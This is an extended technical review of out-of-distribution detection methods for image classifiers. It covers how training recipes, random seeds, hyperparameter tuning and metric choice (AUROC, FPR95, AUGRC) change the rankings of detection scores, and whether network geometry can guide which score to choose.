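MSP does slightly better than the others when the classifier is right but much worse when it is wrong. GRAM does equally well in both cases. This helps GRAM find new classes but also means it does no better than chance at catching the classifier's mistakes on known ones.

The overall AUROC is an average of the first two columns, weighted by accuracy. If a is the share of ID images that the classifier gets right,

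AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified)

With an accuracy of 76%, this gives MSP an AUROC of 0.76 × 90.72 + 0.24 × 67.70 = 85.2%. If accuracy were 55% and the two component AUROCs stayed the same, MSP's AUROC would be 80.4%, while GRAM's would not change.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, had already found a larger version of this problem. They trained 396 classifiers on small image datasets, some with correct labels and some with errors from human annotators or random changes, and tested 20 detectors on each classifier. With about 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%.

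In that study, MSP's median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 50%, no better than chance. Only GRAM, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance had a median of at least 60%. All four use features, and GRAM and one Mahalanobis version also use earlier layers.

Label errors also changed the order of the leading methods. With correct CIFAR-10 labels, the Mahalanobis distance reached 96.07% and GRAM 94.45%. With the worst human labels, about 40% of which were wrong, GRAM reached 88.60% and the Mahalanobis distance 86.74%. These are the best results over several architectures, training runs and checkpoints, so a user who couldn't test on OOD images would probably do worse.

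### Why does GRAM do so well here?

GRAM's high rank is surprising because it was one of the weaker methods on both near-OOD and far-OOD images in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-200 tests. Differences in code may partly explain this. Krumpl and colleagues took their GRAM code from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' version of OpenOOD because it follows the original implementation and uses intermediate layers, which suggests that OpenOOD's own code works differently.

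The results also depend on the test sets. Two of the four OOD categories, extreme and synthetic, contain simple images that the standard ImageNet benchmark leaves out. Results on these sets often vary most between recipes, but GRAM's are stable. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that early layers retain information about simple images that the final features lose. An earlier paper from the same group, *ATS Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Enhancing Out of Distribution Detection Methods* (2024), also used intermediate layers to recover information lost during feature extraction.

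GRAM's results by category appear only in a chart, but its overall AUROC gives a rough limit on how much the simple images could have helped. If GRAM's 89.67% is a plain average over the four categories, then it averaged at least 79.3% on near-OOD and far-OOD, even if it scored perfectly on the extreme and synthetic sets. For comparison, MSP averages 80.6% on those two categories with the standard ResNet-50 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. GRAM must therefore have done reasonably well on photographs too, so the simple images probably don't explain the whole difference.

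The two studies also average over different networks. GRAM rises in the ranking whenever a training recipe hurts the other scoring functions more than it hurts GRAM, and a test with a single recipe can't show this.

GRAM may also do poorly because of the ranges of training values it stores. According to DEEL's software guide *Gram method*, these ranges widen as the training set grows, so many images fall inside them and score zero. This could explain some poor results elsewhere, but Krumpl and colleagues also took GRAM's ranges from training images and still got good results.

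GRAM's stability may not extend to other architectures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got their best GRAM results with a ResNet-18, while results with MLP-Mixers and compact transformers were often below chance. However, Krumpl and colleagues found GRAM fairly robust on four ViT-B/16 networks, so it can work with some transformers.

### The second torchvision recipe

The recipe with the highest accuracy in the Krumpl study also has one of the lowest average AUROCs. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) investigated why in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*. Torchvision's second ResNet-50 is more accurate than its first (80.92% versus 76.18%), but the maximum logit's AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD, is lower (72.84% versus 83.02%). The paper describes this drop of about 10 percentage points as a 12% decrease, which is the relative change.

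The last column of the table shows the effect of retraining only the last layer, a remedy explained below.

| Average AUROC, ResNet-50 | First recipe | Second recipe | Second recipe, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | 77.54% |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | 81.70% |
| GEN | 83.31% | 82.46% | 83.10% |
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | 83.08% |
| Energy | 82.68% | 52.88% | 81.83% |
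| ViM | 82.38% | 57.01% | 83.10% |
| KNN | 80.64% | 79.91% | 79.91% |

KNN moves from last place to second although its AUROC hardly changes, while ASH drops from second to sixth, with an AUROC close to chance. The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.07, so the ranking on one network barely predicts the ranking on the other.

Even energy's advantage over MSP depends on the recipe. With the first network, energy is ahead by 82.7% to 80.6%. With the second, MSP leads by 77.0% to 52.9%. The identity from the discussion of output scores suggests a reason:

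energy score = maximum logit − log MSP

The second term adds more to the energy score when confidence is low. Suppose a familiar image has a maximum logit of 3 and an MSP of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a maximum logit of 2.5 and an MSP of 0.1. Their energy scores are 3.69 and 4.80, so the energy score ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar, even though its MSP and maximum logit are both lower. This is more likely when the maximum logits are close together, as they are with the second recipe.

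### Which part of the recipe does the damage?

The second recipe trains for longer than the first, adjusts the weight decay and averages the weights over time. It also adds two augmentations that change only the image. Random erasing blanks out part of the image, and TrivialAugment applies a random transformation, such as a change in brightness.

The remaining changes affect the labels. Label smoothing takes a little of the target probability from the true class and spreads it over all the classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

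Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet-200, adding one change at a time to the first recipe. They repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD results from their supplement.

| Change to the first recipe | Maximum logit, AUROC | KNN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.01% | 86.54% |
| Longer training | 87.02% | 86.53% |
| Adjusted weight decay | 87.21% | 85.66% |
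| Weight averaging | 87.79% | 86.37% |
| Random erasing | 86.76% | 85.78% |
| TrivialAugment | 86.79% | 85.75% |
| Mixup | 86.48% | 86.12% |
| Label smoothing | 84.00% | 86.26% |
| CutMix | 82.45% | 85.15% |
| Full second recipe | 81.96% | 86.62% |

Only label smoothing and CutMix lower the maximum logit's AUROC by more than a percentage point, and either one puts KNN ahead. The main paper uses "mixup" to mean mixup and CutMix together, but at these settings CutMix causes most of the drop. Mixup's effect also depends on how evenly it blends images. At this mixup setting, most blends consist almost entirely of one image, but at a setting that favours nearly equal blends, the maximum logit's AUROC falls to 81.82%.

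Augmentations that don't change the labels can still affect detection on other datasets. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment raises the maximum logit's near-OOD AUROC from 87.52% to 92.15%, and KNN's lead over the maximum logit shrinks from about 3 points to 0.2.

### Why label smoothing and mixup shrink the largest logit

As in the earlier argument about energy, a training step of size η with ordinary labels raises the true class's logit by η(1 − p_y). Since p_y, the probability of the true class, never quite reaches 1, there is always some upward pressure. Label smoothing with strength β changes the target for the true class from 1 to 1 − β + β/C, where C is the number of classes, so the step becomes

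η(1 − β + β/C − p_y)

Suppose the toy network's familiar input A is a training image of class 1, and the network gives that class a probability of 0.953. Ordinary training would raise the class 1 logit by 0.047η. Label smoothing with β = 0.1 and two classes makes the target 0.95, so it would lower the logit by 0.003η instead. With a thousand classes, the smoothed loss is lowest when the true logit is about 9.1 above the others, whereas with ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as this lead grows.

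Mixup has a similar effect. For an equal blend of a dog image and a cat image, the target is 0.5 for each class, so the loss increases when the model scores one class much higher than the other.

Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup shrink the maximum logit by a larger percentage for ID images than for OOD images. This can make detection worse, whereas lowering every image's maximum logit by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose an ID image has a maximum logit of 10 and an OOD image has 8. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, so the OOD image now scores higher.

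They prove that such a difference lowers the AUROC, but their derivation doesn't explain why ID images lose more. This is probably because smoothing and mixup mainly limit large leads, which are more common among ID images.

This helps explain why earlier work was more favourable to mixup. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that networks trained with mixup were noticeably less confident on unseen classes and random noise. But if confidence falls even more on familiar images, the detector gets worse at separating the two groups. The recommendation may also depend on the score and the data, since mixup and CutMix together raised KNN's near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 from 90.64% to 91.58% in Xiong and colleagues' tests.

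KNN is less exposed to the problem because it doesn't use the logits. Xiong and colleagues argue that the damage is greatest in the last layer and weaker in earlier layers. KNN also normalises the feature vectors, which protects it from recipes that only shorten them all. GEN uses the last layer, but its AUROC falls by less than one point with the second ResNet-50, perhaps because it ignores the overall level of the logits.

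### Retraining only the last layer

If most of the damage is in the last layer, a user can keep the feature extractor and replace only that layer. Xiong and colleagues' method, AugDelete, stores the features of the training images and trains a new last layer on them with ordinary labels, without mixup or CutMix. Using only 10% of the training images gives a large improvement, and the benefit levels off at 20% to 30%.

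With the second ResNet-50, a new last layer restores the maximum logit's AUROC to 83.08%, slightly above its result on the first network. FPR95 improves from 84.75% to 63.11% but remains worse than the first network's 53.02%. Accuracy falls from 80.92% to 80.31%, but using the original last layer to predict labels and the new one only to compute the score could avoid this loss.

Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Xiong and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-200 network trained with the first recipe, its near-OOD AUROC hardly changed (from 82.90% to 82.92%) and its far-OOD AUROC fell slightly. The same step raised near-OOD AUROC from 78.11% to 82.79% for the second recipe.

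AugDelete also changes the last section's comparison between architectures. Xiong and colleagues evidently tested the same ViT-B/16 as Zhang and colleagues, since the accuracy and energy results match. A new last layer raises energy's AUROC on this network from 62.41% to 80.13% on near-OOD and from 78.98% to 92.69% on far-OOD. Energy then performs better than it does on the standard ResNet-50 and about as well as the relative Mahalanobis distance does on the same transformer. Much of energy's apparent weakness on this transformer therefore came from the network's last layer rather than its architecture.

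ASH improves too. On a Swin-T, its far-OOD AUROC rises from 71.93% to 89.30%, but this is still below energy's 91.40%. A new last layer can't remove negative features or the problems they cause for pruning.

AugDelete is only loosely a post-hoc method, since it requires labelled training images and some retraining. But it takes much less work than training a new network, and retraining the entire network on ImageNet brought only mixed further gains.

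### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

The idea that better classifiers are also better detectors comes from comparisons between many networks. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 between accuracy and detection performance at most of the difficulty levels they tested. Among the most accurate fifth of their networks, though, the correlations were only 0.34 to 0.43.

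The relationship also varies by score. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that it was strongest for MSP and generally weaker for methods that use earlier layers. The weighted average above explains part of this difference. MSP separates misclassified familiar images from OOD images poorly, so its overall AUROC rises when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, even if its AUROC against OOD images stays the same for both the correctly classified and the misclassified images.

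For modern ResNet-50s, higher accuracy alone has little effect on MSP's overall AUROC. Raising accuracy from 76.19% to 80.92% while keeping MSP's two component AUROCs fixed would add only 1.1 points. A change such as label smoothing can easily cancel that gain.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, would predict detection performance better. Calibration error and AUROC had an overall correlation of only −0.17, which was mostly due to the networks with adversarial training. The two had little or no relationship in the other groups of recipes.

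High accuracy doesn't by itself make detection worse. RegMixup, for example, trains on mixed images but also keeps the ordinary loss on unmixed ones. In Xiong and colleagues' ImageNet-200 tests, it raised accuracy from 86.37% to 87.58% and left the maximum logit's AUROC almost unchanged, at 86.97% compared with 87.00%. Krumpl and colleagues found a higher average AUROC for RegMixup than for mixup, 88.14% compared with 84.13%, although mixup had the higher accuracy.

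Xiong and colleagues say that, after AugDelete, more accurate networks detect out-of-distribution inputs at least about as well as less accurate ones. The ResNet-50 trained with timm's A1 recipe supports this, since a new last layer raises energy's AUROC from 81.81% to 89.60%, about 7 points above the first torchvision network. A WideResNet-50 is an exception. After AugDelete, its second version is more accurate than its first (81.45% vs. 78.50%), but the maximum logit's average AUROC is lower (80.3% vs. 83.9%). Some of the damage in the second version is probably in the features, which a new last layer can't repair.

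## How much of a reported gain is due to seed, tuning or metric?

Krumpl and colleagues had only one network for each recipe, so some of the differences they found could come from the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) measured the seed's effect in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* by training a large ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed.

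They ran seven scores on each network. Two of these use the local outlier factor (LOF), which checks whether an input's features lie in a sparser region than those of its nearest neighbours. Detection varied far more between seeds than accuracy, which averaged 92.73% with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.27 points.

| AUROC over ten seeds | SVHN, mean (SD) | SVHN, highest minus lowest | CIFAR-100, mean (SD) | CIFAR-100, highest minus lowest |
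|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.77% (1.09) | 3.28 | 85.87% (0.42) | 1.34 |
| Maximum logit | 84.35% (1.51) | 4.76 | 87.74% (0.42) | 1.28 |
| Energy | 84.27% (1.52) | 4.77 | 87.77% (0.42) | 1.29 |
| LOF, Euclidean distance | 82.96% (7.03) | 27.81 | 60.15% (3.82) | 13.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30% (6.29) | 23.01 | 63.94% (6.84) | 21.53 |
| KNN | 76.84% (14.89) | 50.02 | 64.27% (7.68) | 24.13 |
| LOF, cosine distance | 70.80% (6.30) | 22.39 | 57.76% (3.38) | 9.07 |

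On SVHN, KNN was the best of the seven scores with one seed and the worst with another. Several of the ten networks must have differed, because the share of SVHN images that KNN rejected at the 95% threshold had an SD of 19 points over a range of 47, and that SD is too large for a single outlier to explain. KNN's AUROC figures alone don't establish this, since nine networks near 82% and one near 32% would give about the same mean, SD and range.

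Szyc and colleagues overstate the effect of the seed on scores that use logits when they conclude that choosing it could put the methods in almost any order. MSP was among the top three on SVHN with every seed, and on CIFAR-100 energy, the maximum logit and MSP ranked first, second and third with all ten seeds.

On CIFAR-100, energy beat the maximum logit with every seed, even though its average lead was only 0.03 points, far less than the standard deviation of either score across seeds. The lead was consistent because changing the seed moved both scores together. To compare two scores, we therefore need the spread of their difference on the same networks rather than the spread of each score separately.

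### Implementation, stopping point and data split

Results can also depend on which implementation of ResNet is used. Networks designed for ImageNet need changes to suit CIFAR's small images, and programmers make these changes differently. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 92.91% to 94.50%. On SVHN, the maximum logit's AUROC was 88.99%, 80.05% and 70.13% for the three versions. KNN's AUROC stayed between 88.94% and 93.61%, although KNN had varied most between seeds.

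The final ranking can also depend on when training stops, as it did on SVHN, where the AUROC of every score fluctuated over the last few dozen epochs while accuracy barely changed. In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also found that detection performance varied sharply late in training and sometimes got worse as the training error approached zero.

Szyc and colleagues pooled CIFAR-10's training and test images and re-split them ten different ways. Four of the seven scores ranked first on SVHN in at least one split, and KNN's AUROC varied by 11.68 points. With a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-100, every score's AUROC on SVHN varied by more than 10 points.

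By contrast, the choice of OOD images from a given dataset made little difference. Across 100 random samples of 10,000 images, no score's AUROC varied by more than 1.5 points, and the ranking by AUROC barely changed. A confidence interval that accounts only for the sampling of test images therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

The seed probably doesn't explain the largest effects of the training recipe. In the same study, energy's AUROC on SVHN was 91.97% when training used random shifts and rotations, but 29.08% when it used mixup. This 63-point gap is far larger than energy's range across seeds, which was less than 5 points.

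### Why does detection vary when accuracy doesn't?

Szyc and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only has to separate its classes, whereas KNN, LOF and the Mahalanobis distance depend on where the features of each class lie. Two networks can separate the classes equally well but arrange the features differently. The ResNet in their study has about 2,000 features, and 5,000 training images per class are not many for describing a region with so many dimensions.

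This explanation fits the ResNet results, where the feature-based scores varied most, but not their results on text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort news articles into three subjects, and used articles on a fourth subject as OOD inputs. Over eight seeds, accuracy had an SD of 0.11 points. MSP's AUROC had an SD of 11.79 points and a range of 35.68, while the Mahalanobis distance had an SD of 2.57 and a range of 8.27.

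Here an output score was the least stable. This can happen because training on familiar inputs determines neither the logits nor the features of unfamiliar ones. Whether the logits or the features vary more seems to depend on the network and the data.

### Why does OpenOOD find so little variation?

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, and KNN's AUROC had an SD of only 0.20 points on near-OOD images and 0.14 on far-OOD images. Different test sets explain little of the disagreement between the two studies. The far-OOD figure averages four datasets, including SVHN. Even if only SVHN varied between runs, its SD would be 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 points, far below 14.89.

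Three runs can also miss rare failures. If two seeds in ten produced a bad network, three runs would miss both kinds of failure about half the time. But KNN's average result was very different as well, so the networks themselves must have differed:

| KNN, trained on CIFAR-10 | OOD images | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szyc and colleagues, ten seeds | CIFAR-100 | 92.73% | 64.27% | 7.68 |
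| Szyc and colleagues, ten data splits | CIFAR-100 | 94.41% | 82.05% | 4.06 |
| Zhang and colleagues, three runs | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 95.06% | 90.64% | 0.20 |

KNN performed better and varied less with the more accurate networks. A ResNet-18 also has about a quarter as many features as the larger ResNet. Zhang and colleagues trained for a fixed 100 epochs and lowered the learning rate smoothly towards zero, so the weights changed little at the end. Szyc and colleagues stopped once the training loss had not improved for ten epochs. Any of these differences could affect the results, and separating their effects would require changing one at a time.

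Some scores in OpenOOD have a larger spread. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD images, the SD was 1.04 points for ASH, 2.40 for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 4.83 for GRAM.

Small variations can change the winner when methods are close. The first version of OpenOOD used one training run per method, and the best method led the second-best by 0.1 to 2.5 points on the eight benchmarks that Szyc and colleagues list. On CIFAR-10 far-OOD, KNN led ViM by 0.1 points. In version 1.5, ViM leads by 0.5 points, although other details of the benchmark also changed.

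The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain. Suppose the difference between two scores varies across networks with an SD of 1 point. With three networks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about ±2.5 points, so a one-point gain could easily be chance. With ten networks, the interval is about ±0.7 points.

Many papers reuse the same trained networks. For example, *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, a 2025 method paper, tests its method on the three CIFAR-10 networks that its benchmark specifies. Reuse saves computation and lets researchers compare methods on identical networks, but a method that happens to suit those three will score well in every paper that uses them.

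ImageNet comparisons usually rest on even fewer training runs. Zhang and colleagues used a single downloaded ResNet-50 for post-hoc methods, so their ImageNet-1K results have no SD. Their three runs on ImageNet-200 give a rough idea of the missing uncertainty. The near-OOD SD there was 0.98 points for ReAct and below 0.2 for MSP, KNN and ASH. ASH's 0.79-point lead over ReAct on ImageNet-1K near-OOD could therefore be due to chance variation between training runs, but its 10.5-point lead over MSP on far-OOD almost certainly isn't.

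Stable accuracy across seeds does not guarantee that other metrics are stable on larger datasets either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the accuracy of ResNet-50s on ImageNet had an SD of 0.1 points over 50 seeds. The paper itself found an SD of 28.8 points over ten seeds for certified robustness, the share of inputs whose label provably stays the same under any small change to the input.

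### How much does tuning matter?

Some scores have nothing to tune, while others have dozens of possible settings. The table lists the values that Krumpl and colleagues tried on each network.

| Score | Setting | Values searched |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis, ViM | none | none |
| KNN | number of neighbours, k | 5, from 50 to 1,000 |
| ReAct | clipping percentile | 6, from 70 to 99 |
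| ASH and SCALE | percentile | 7, from 65 to 95 |
| ODIN | temperature and size of the pixel shift | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| GEN | γ and number of classes, M | 7 × 6 = 42 |

(ViM does have a subspace dimension, but a fixed rule sets it.)

A poor setting can worsen results by more than most new methods improve them. In the original tests on a ResNet-50, a bad percentile raised ReAct's average FPR95 by 43 points and SCALE's near-OOD FPR95 by 19.

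ODIN is sensitive to the size of its pixel shift. Tajwar and colleagues found that the best size depended on the OOD dataset and the number of training images. A poor choice made ODIN worse than MSP, so they set the shift to zero when they had no OOD images for tuning.

Early papers often tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on images from the OOD test sets. Both methods did much worse when Lee and colleagues tuned them on adversarial images instead.

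Tuning and testing on the same images also favors methods with more settings. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good, and their measured AUROCs differ only by independent noise with an SD of 0.5 points. The best of seven settings will then look about 0.7 points better than it is, and the best of 42 about 1.1 points better. Real settings are not independent, so the bias would usually be smaller.

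OpenOOD v1.5 removes this bias by tuning on separate validation images. For CIFAR, it uses 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that it leaves out of the test set. For ImageNet, it uses images from OpenImage-O. But the rest of each collection serves as a test set, so the tuning assumes some knowledge, which a user may not have, of the out-of-distribution inputs a detector will receive.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several detectors on different OOD sets from OpenOOD and tested them on the same images. With both a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, the choice of tuning set changed FPR95 enough to reorder the detectors. Tuning on random noise avoids the need for OOD images, but they found that the results then depend on the strength of the noise.

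### AUROC and FPR95 can choose different winners

FPR95 is measured at only one threshold, so it can rank methods differently from AUROC, as it did for energy and MSP. It also did so in the averages over ten seeds. MSP had the best average AUROC on SVHN, at 85.77%, against 82.96% for the Euclidean version of LOF. But LOF had the best average FPR95, at 62.27%, against 74.50% for MSP, according to the supplement by Szyc and colleagues.

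The same can happen when comparing networks. Two of the ResNet-50s that Krumpl and colleagues tested had the same average AUROC over all detectors and test sets, 84.65%, but one had an average FPR95 of 47.16% and the other 57.85%.

FPR95 is more relevant to a user who must accept 95% of familiar inputs, while AUROC is more useful when the threshold is undecided. Reporting both prevents researchers from choosing the metric after seeing which one favours their method.

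### Risk and coverage

Neither metric depends on whether the classifier's label is correct. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that a detector's usual purpose is to prevent wrong answers, so they recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the share of those accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. An accepted OOD input always counts as an error because no available label is right.

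AURC rewards both an accurate classifier and a score that ranks the classifier's errors last. When Jaeger and colleagues used it to compare scores on new classes, corrupted images and ordinary test images, a softmax baseline equivalent to MSP did best overall. For tests of new classes alone, they recommend leaving out familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The usual OOD test rewards a score for accepting these images, whereas AURC would penalise it.

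Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a problem with AURC. At low coverage the detector accepts few inputs, so a single confident error produces a very high risk. They propose the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. If a is the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set, including OOD inputs, and AUROC_f is the probability that a correct prediction outscores an error, then

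AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Suppose a classifier makes two errors in ten predictions, and two scores rank the predictions from most to least confident:

| Positions of the two errors | AUROC_f | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th | 50% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4th and 5th | 37.5% | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The second ranking is worse by AUROC_f and AUGRC but much better by AURC, because the first ranking has an error at the very top. A user who accepts only the most confident predictions might also prefer the second ranking. However, Traub and colleagues found that the most confident errors on CIFAR-10 were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled images. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

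When several post-hoc scores use the same classifier and test set, a is fixed in the formula, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC_f does. If the test set leaves out misclassified familiar images, AUROC_f is the ordinary OOD AUROC on the remaining images. AUGRC is most useful for comparing methods that change the classifier. It also depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test set, so AUGRC results from test sets with different shares aren't comparable.

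### What should a comparison report?

Szyc and colleagues ask researchers to describe every relevant experimental detail and to give confidence intervals from several training runs, while acknowledging that retraining large networks is expensive. Together with the evidence on tuning and metrics, this suggests a minimum:

- **Network:** the exact implementation or downloaded weights, the training recipe, the rule for stopping and the accuracy.
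- **Repeated runs:** results from several independently trained networks, with the average difference between methods on the same networks and its confidence interval. A result from one checkpoint should be labelled as such.
- **Tuning:** the settings tried for every method, including the older ones, and the images used to choose between them.
- **Code:** the version of each score. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had to modify some of OpenOOD's detectors to match the original implementations more closely.
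- **Metrics:** AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD dataset, with a note on which class counts as positive and whether the ID images include misclassified ones. If the method changes the classifier, AUGRC as well.

Reporting ties would also help. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) trained five networks for each combination of architecture and training method, then grouped the best score with any they could not statistically distinguish from it. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight of their 20 scores tied for first place on far-OOD images under the usual split into near-OOD and far-OOD.

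## Can the right score be chosen without out-of-distribution data?

A user who has a trained classifier but no OOD images can't measure a score's AUROC or FPR95. Published benchmarks are a poor substitute, because rankings change with the network and the test data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether measurements of the network's features could guide the choice of score instead.

### Neural collapse

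The measurements describe neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in a classifier's training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean. The class means, measured from the centre of all the features, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. The angle between any two means is 120° with three classes and about 96° with ten. The last layer's weight vectors form the same arrangement, and each one lines up with the mean of its class.

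Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe each network with eight numbers computed from its weights and training images. One is the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between them. Six are based on the lengths and angles of the class means and weight vectors. The last, self-duality, measures the mismatch between the weights and the class means. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

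Collapse could plausibly affect which score works best. If every class is a tight cluster, the direction of its mean describes the class well. If the weights don't line up with the means, the distance to a decision boundary contains information that the distance to a mean does not.

### Groups of tied winners

The main experiments used 280 VGG-13s (an older convolutional network) and 40 fine-tuned ViTs. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 larger ones, and TinyImageNet. The VGG-13s also differed in their training method.

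Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data, measured using the features of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. SVHN, for example, is mid for networks trained on CIFAR but far for those trained on TinyImageNet. They compared 22 scores, mainly by AUGRC, counting only familiar images that the classifier labels correctly.

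Their analysis returns a group of scores tied for best. It ranks the scores on each test and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, it compares every pair of scores. The top group contains the best score and others that are tied, meaning that no two members of the group differ significantly. Suppose A ranks best and is tied with B, and B is tied with C, but A is significantly better than C. The top group is then A and B.

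These pairwise tests aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. A correction would only add scores to the groups, so a score's inclusion in a group is more certain than another score's exclusion.

The table lists some of the most frequent winners. CTM is a cosine score that compares an image's features with those typical of a class. Like ViM's residual, PCA reconstruction error measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. In kernel PCA, those directions can curve.

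| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the classifier's mistakes | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | energy, maximum logit | no dominant family |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, ViM's residual alone |

Collapse was also stronger on the VGG-13s than on the ViTs. Self-duality, which is lower when collapse is stronger, averaged 0.03 to 0.13 on the VGG-13s, depending on the training data, and 0.85 to 1.27 on the ViTs. Scores based on class means and boundaries therefore did best where collapse was strong, and residual scores did best where it was weak.

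For the ViTs trained on CIFAR-100, the middle category breaks up the eight-way tie on far-OOD. Kernel PCA error alone ranks first on mid-OOD, while ViM and its residual tie for first on far-OOD.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared pairs of networks to test whether those with similar geometry also had similar score rankings. The correlation between differences in geometry and differences in ranking was 0.70 for the ViTs and 0.37 to 0.63 for the three VGG-13 training methods. Controlling for classification performance lowered the range to 0.32 to 0.59, so the geometry isn't merely a stand-in for how well a network classifies. These correlations don't prove that collapse causes the rankings to change. A direct test would be to train networks with controlled degrees of collapse.

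### From geometry to a shortlist

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then predicted which scores would perform best on a new network. For each score, they fitted a logistic regression that uses the eight numbers to estimate the probability that the score belongs to the top group. Scores with a probability of at least 50% go on the shortlist. They fitted the regressions on the VGG-13s and applied them unchanged to 56 ResNet-18s.

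They measured the cost of a wrong choice as regret, the AUGRC of the best score on the shortlist minus that of the best score overall. In thousandths of AUGRC, the results were:

| Regret on ResNet-18s | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed choice (always CTM) | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

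The predicted shortlist cuts regret by 55% on near-OOD, 75% on mid-OOD and 80% on far-OOD compared with always using CTM. But it contains about eight scores, and regret is measured using only the best of them, which a user without OOD data can't identify. Random shortlists, measured the same way, achieve 54%, 81% and 55% of these reductions, and the geometry accounts for the rest.

In one of the paper's examples, a ResNet-18 is trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on iSUN. The shortlist has nine scores, including CTM, the best of all 22, so its regret is zero. Someone who had to pick a single score at random would have an average regret of 3.5 when picking from the shortlist, compared with 8.5 when picking from all 22. The shortlist leaves out the two worst scores but includes ViM, which has a regret of 12.2. The regression's most confident recommendation, fDBD, has a regret of 1.9.

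Geometry helped most in choosing among scores that use the features. Even there, always using CTM did slightly better on near-OOD, with a regret of 1.58 against 1.76. Among scores that use only the outputs, the predicted shortlist was no better than a random one.

The method also transferred poorly to other kinds of network. The "probes" in the next table are linear classifiers trained on the features of DINOv2 and CLIP. The best fixed score is the one that turned out best for each group of networks.

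| Regret, near / mid / far | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Best fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViTs | 1.44 / 4.04 / 3.43 | 1.30 / 3.22 / 1.03 | 5.85 / 3.67 / 5.90 |
| Probes | 4.32 / 1.63 / 8.08 | 1.84 / 2.63 / 1.28 | 6.03 / 2.07 / 0.85 |

On the ViTs, the random shortlist had a lower average regret in every category. The regressions had learned which scores work best on VGG-13s, so they rarely recommended the residual and reconstruction scores that do well on ViTs. Training them on ViTs as well didn't fix this.

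On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlist had an average regret of 1.05, far below the 4.64 of the best fixed score but only slightly below the 1.25 of a random shortlist. The most encouraging result came from 16 ResNet-50s with different training recipes, where the predicted shortlist had a near-OOD regret of 0.30, compared with 1.03 for a random shortlist. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that geometry may help in choosing a score when rankings change between recipes, as Krumpl and colleagues found they do.

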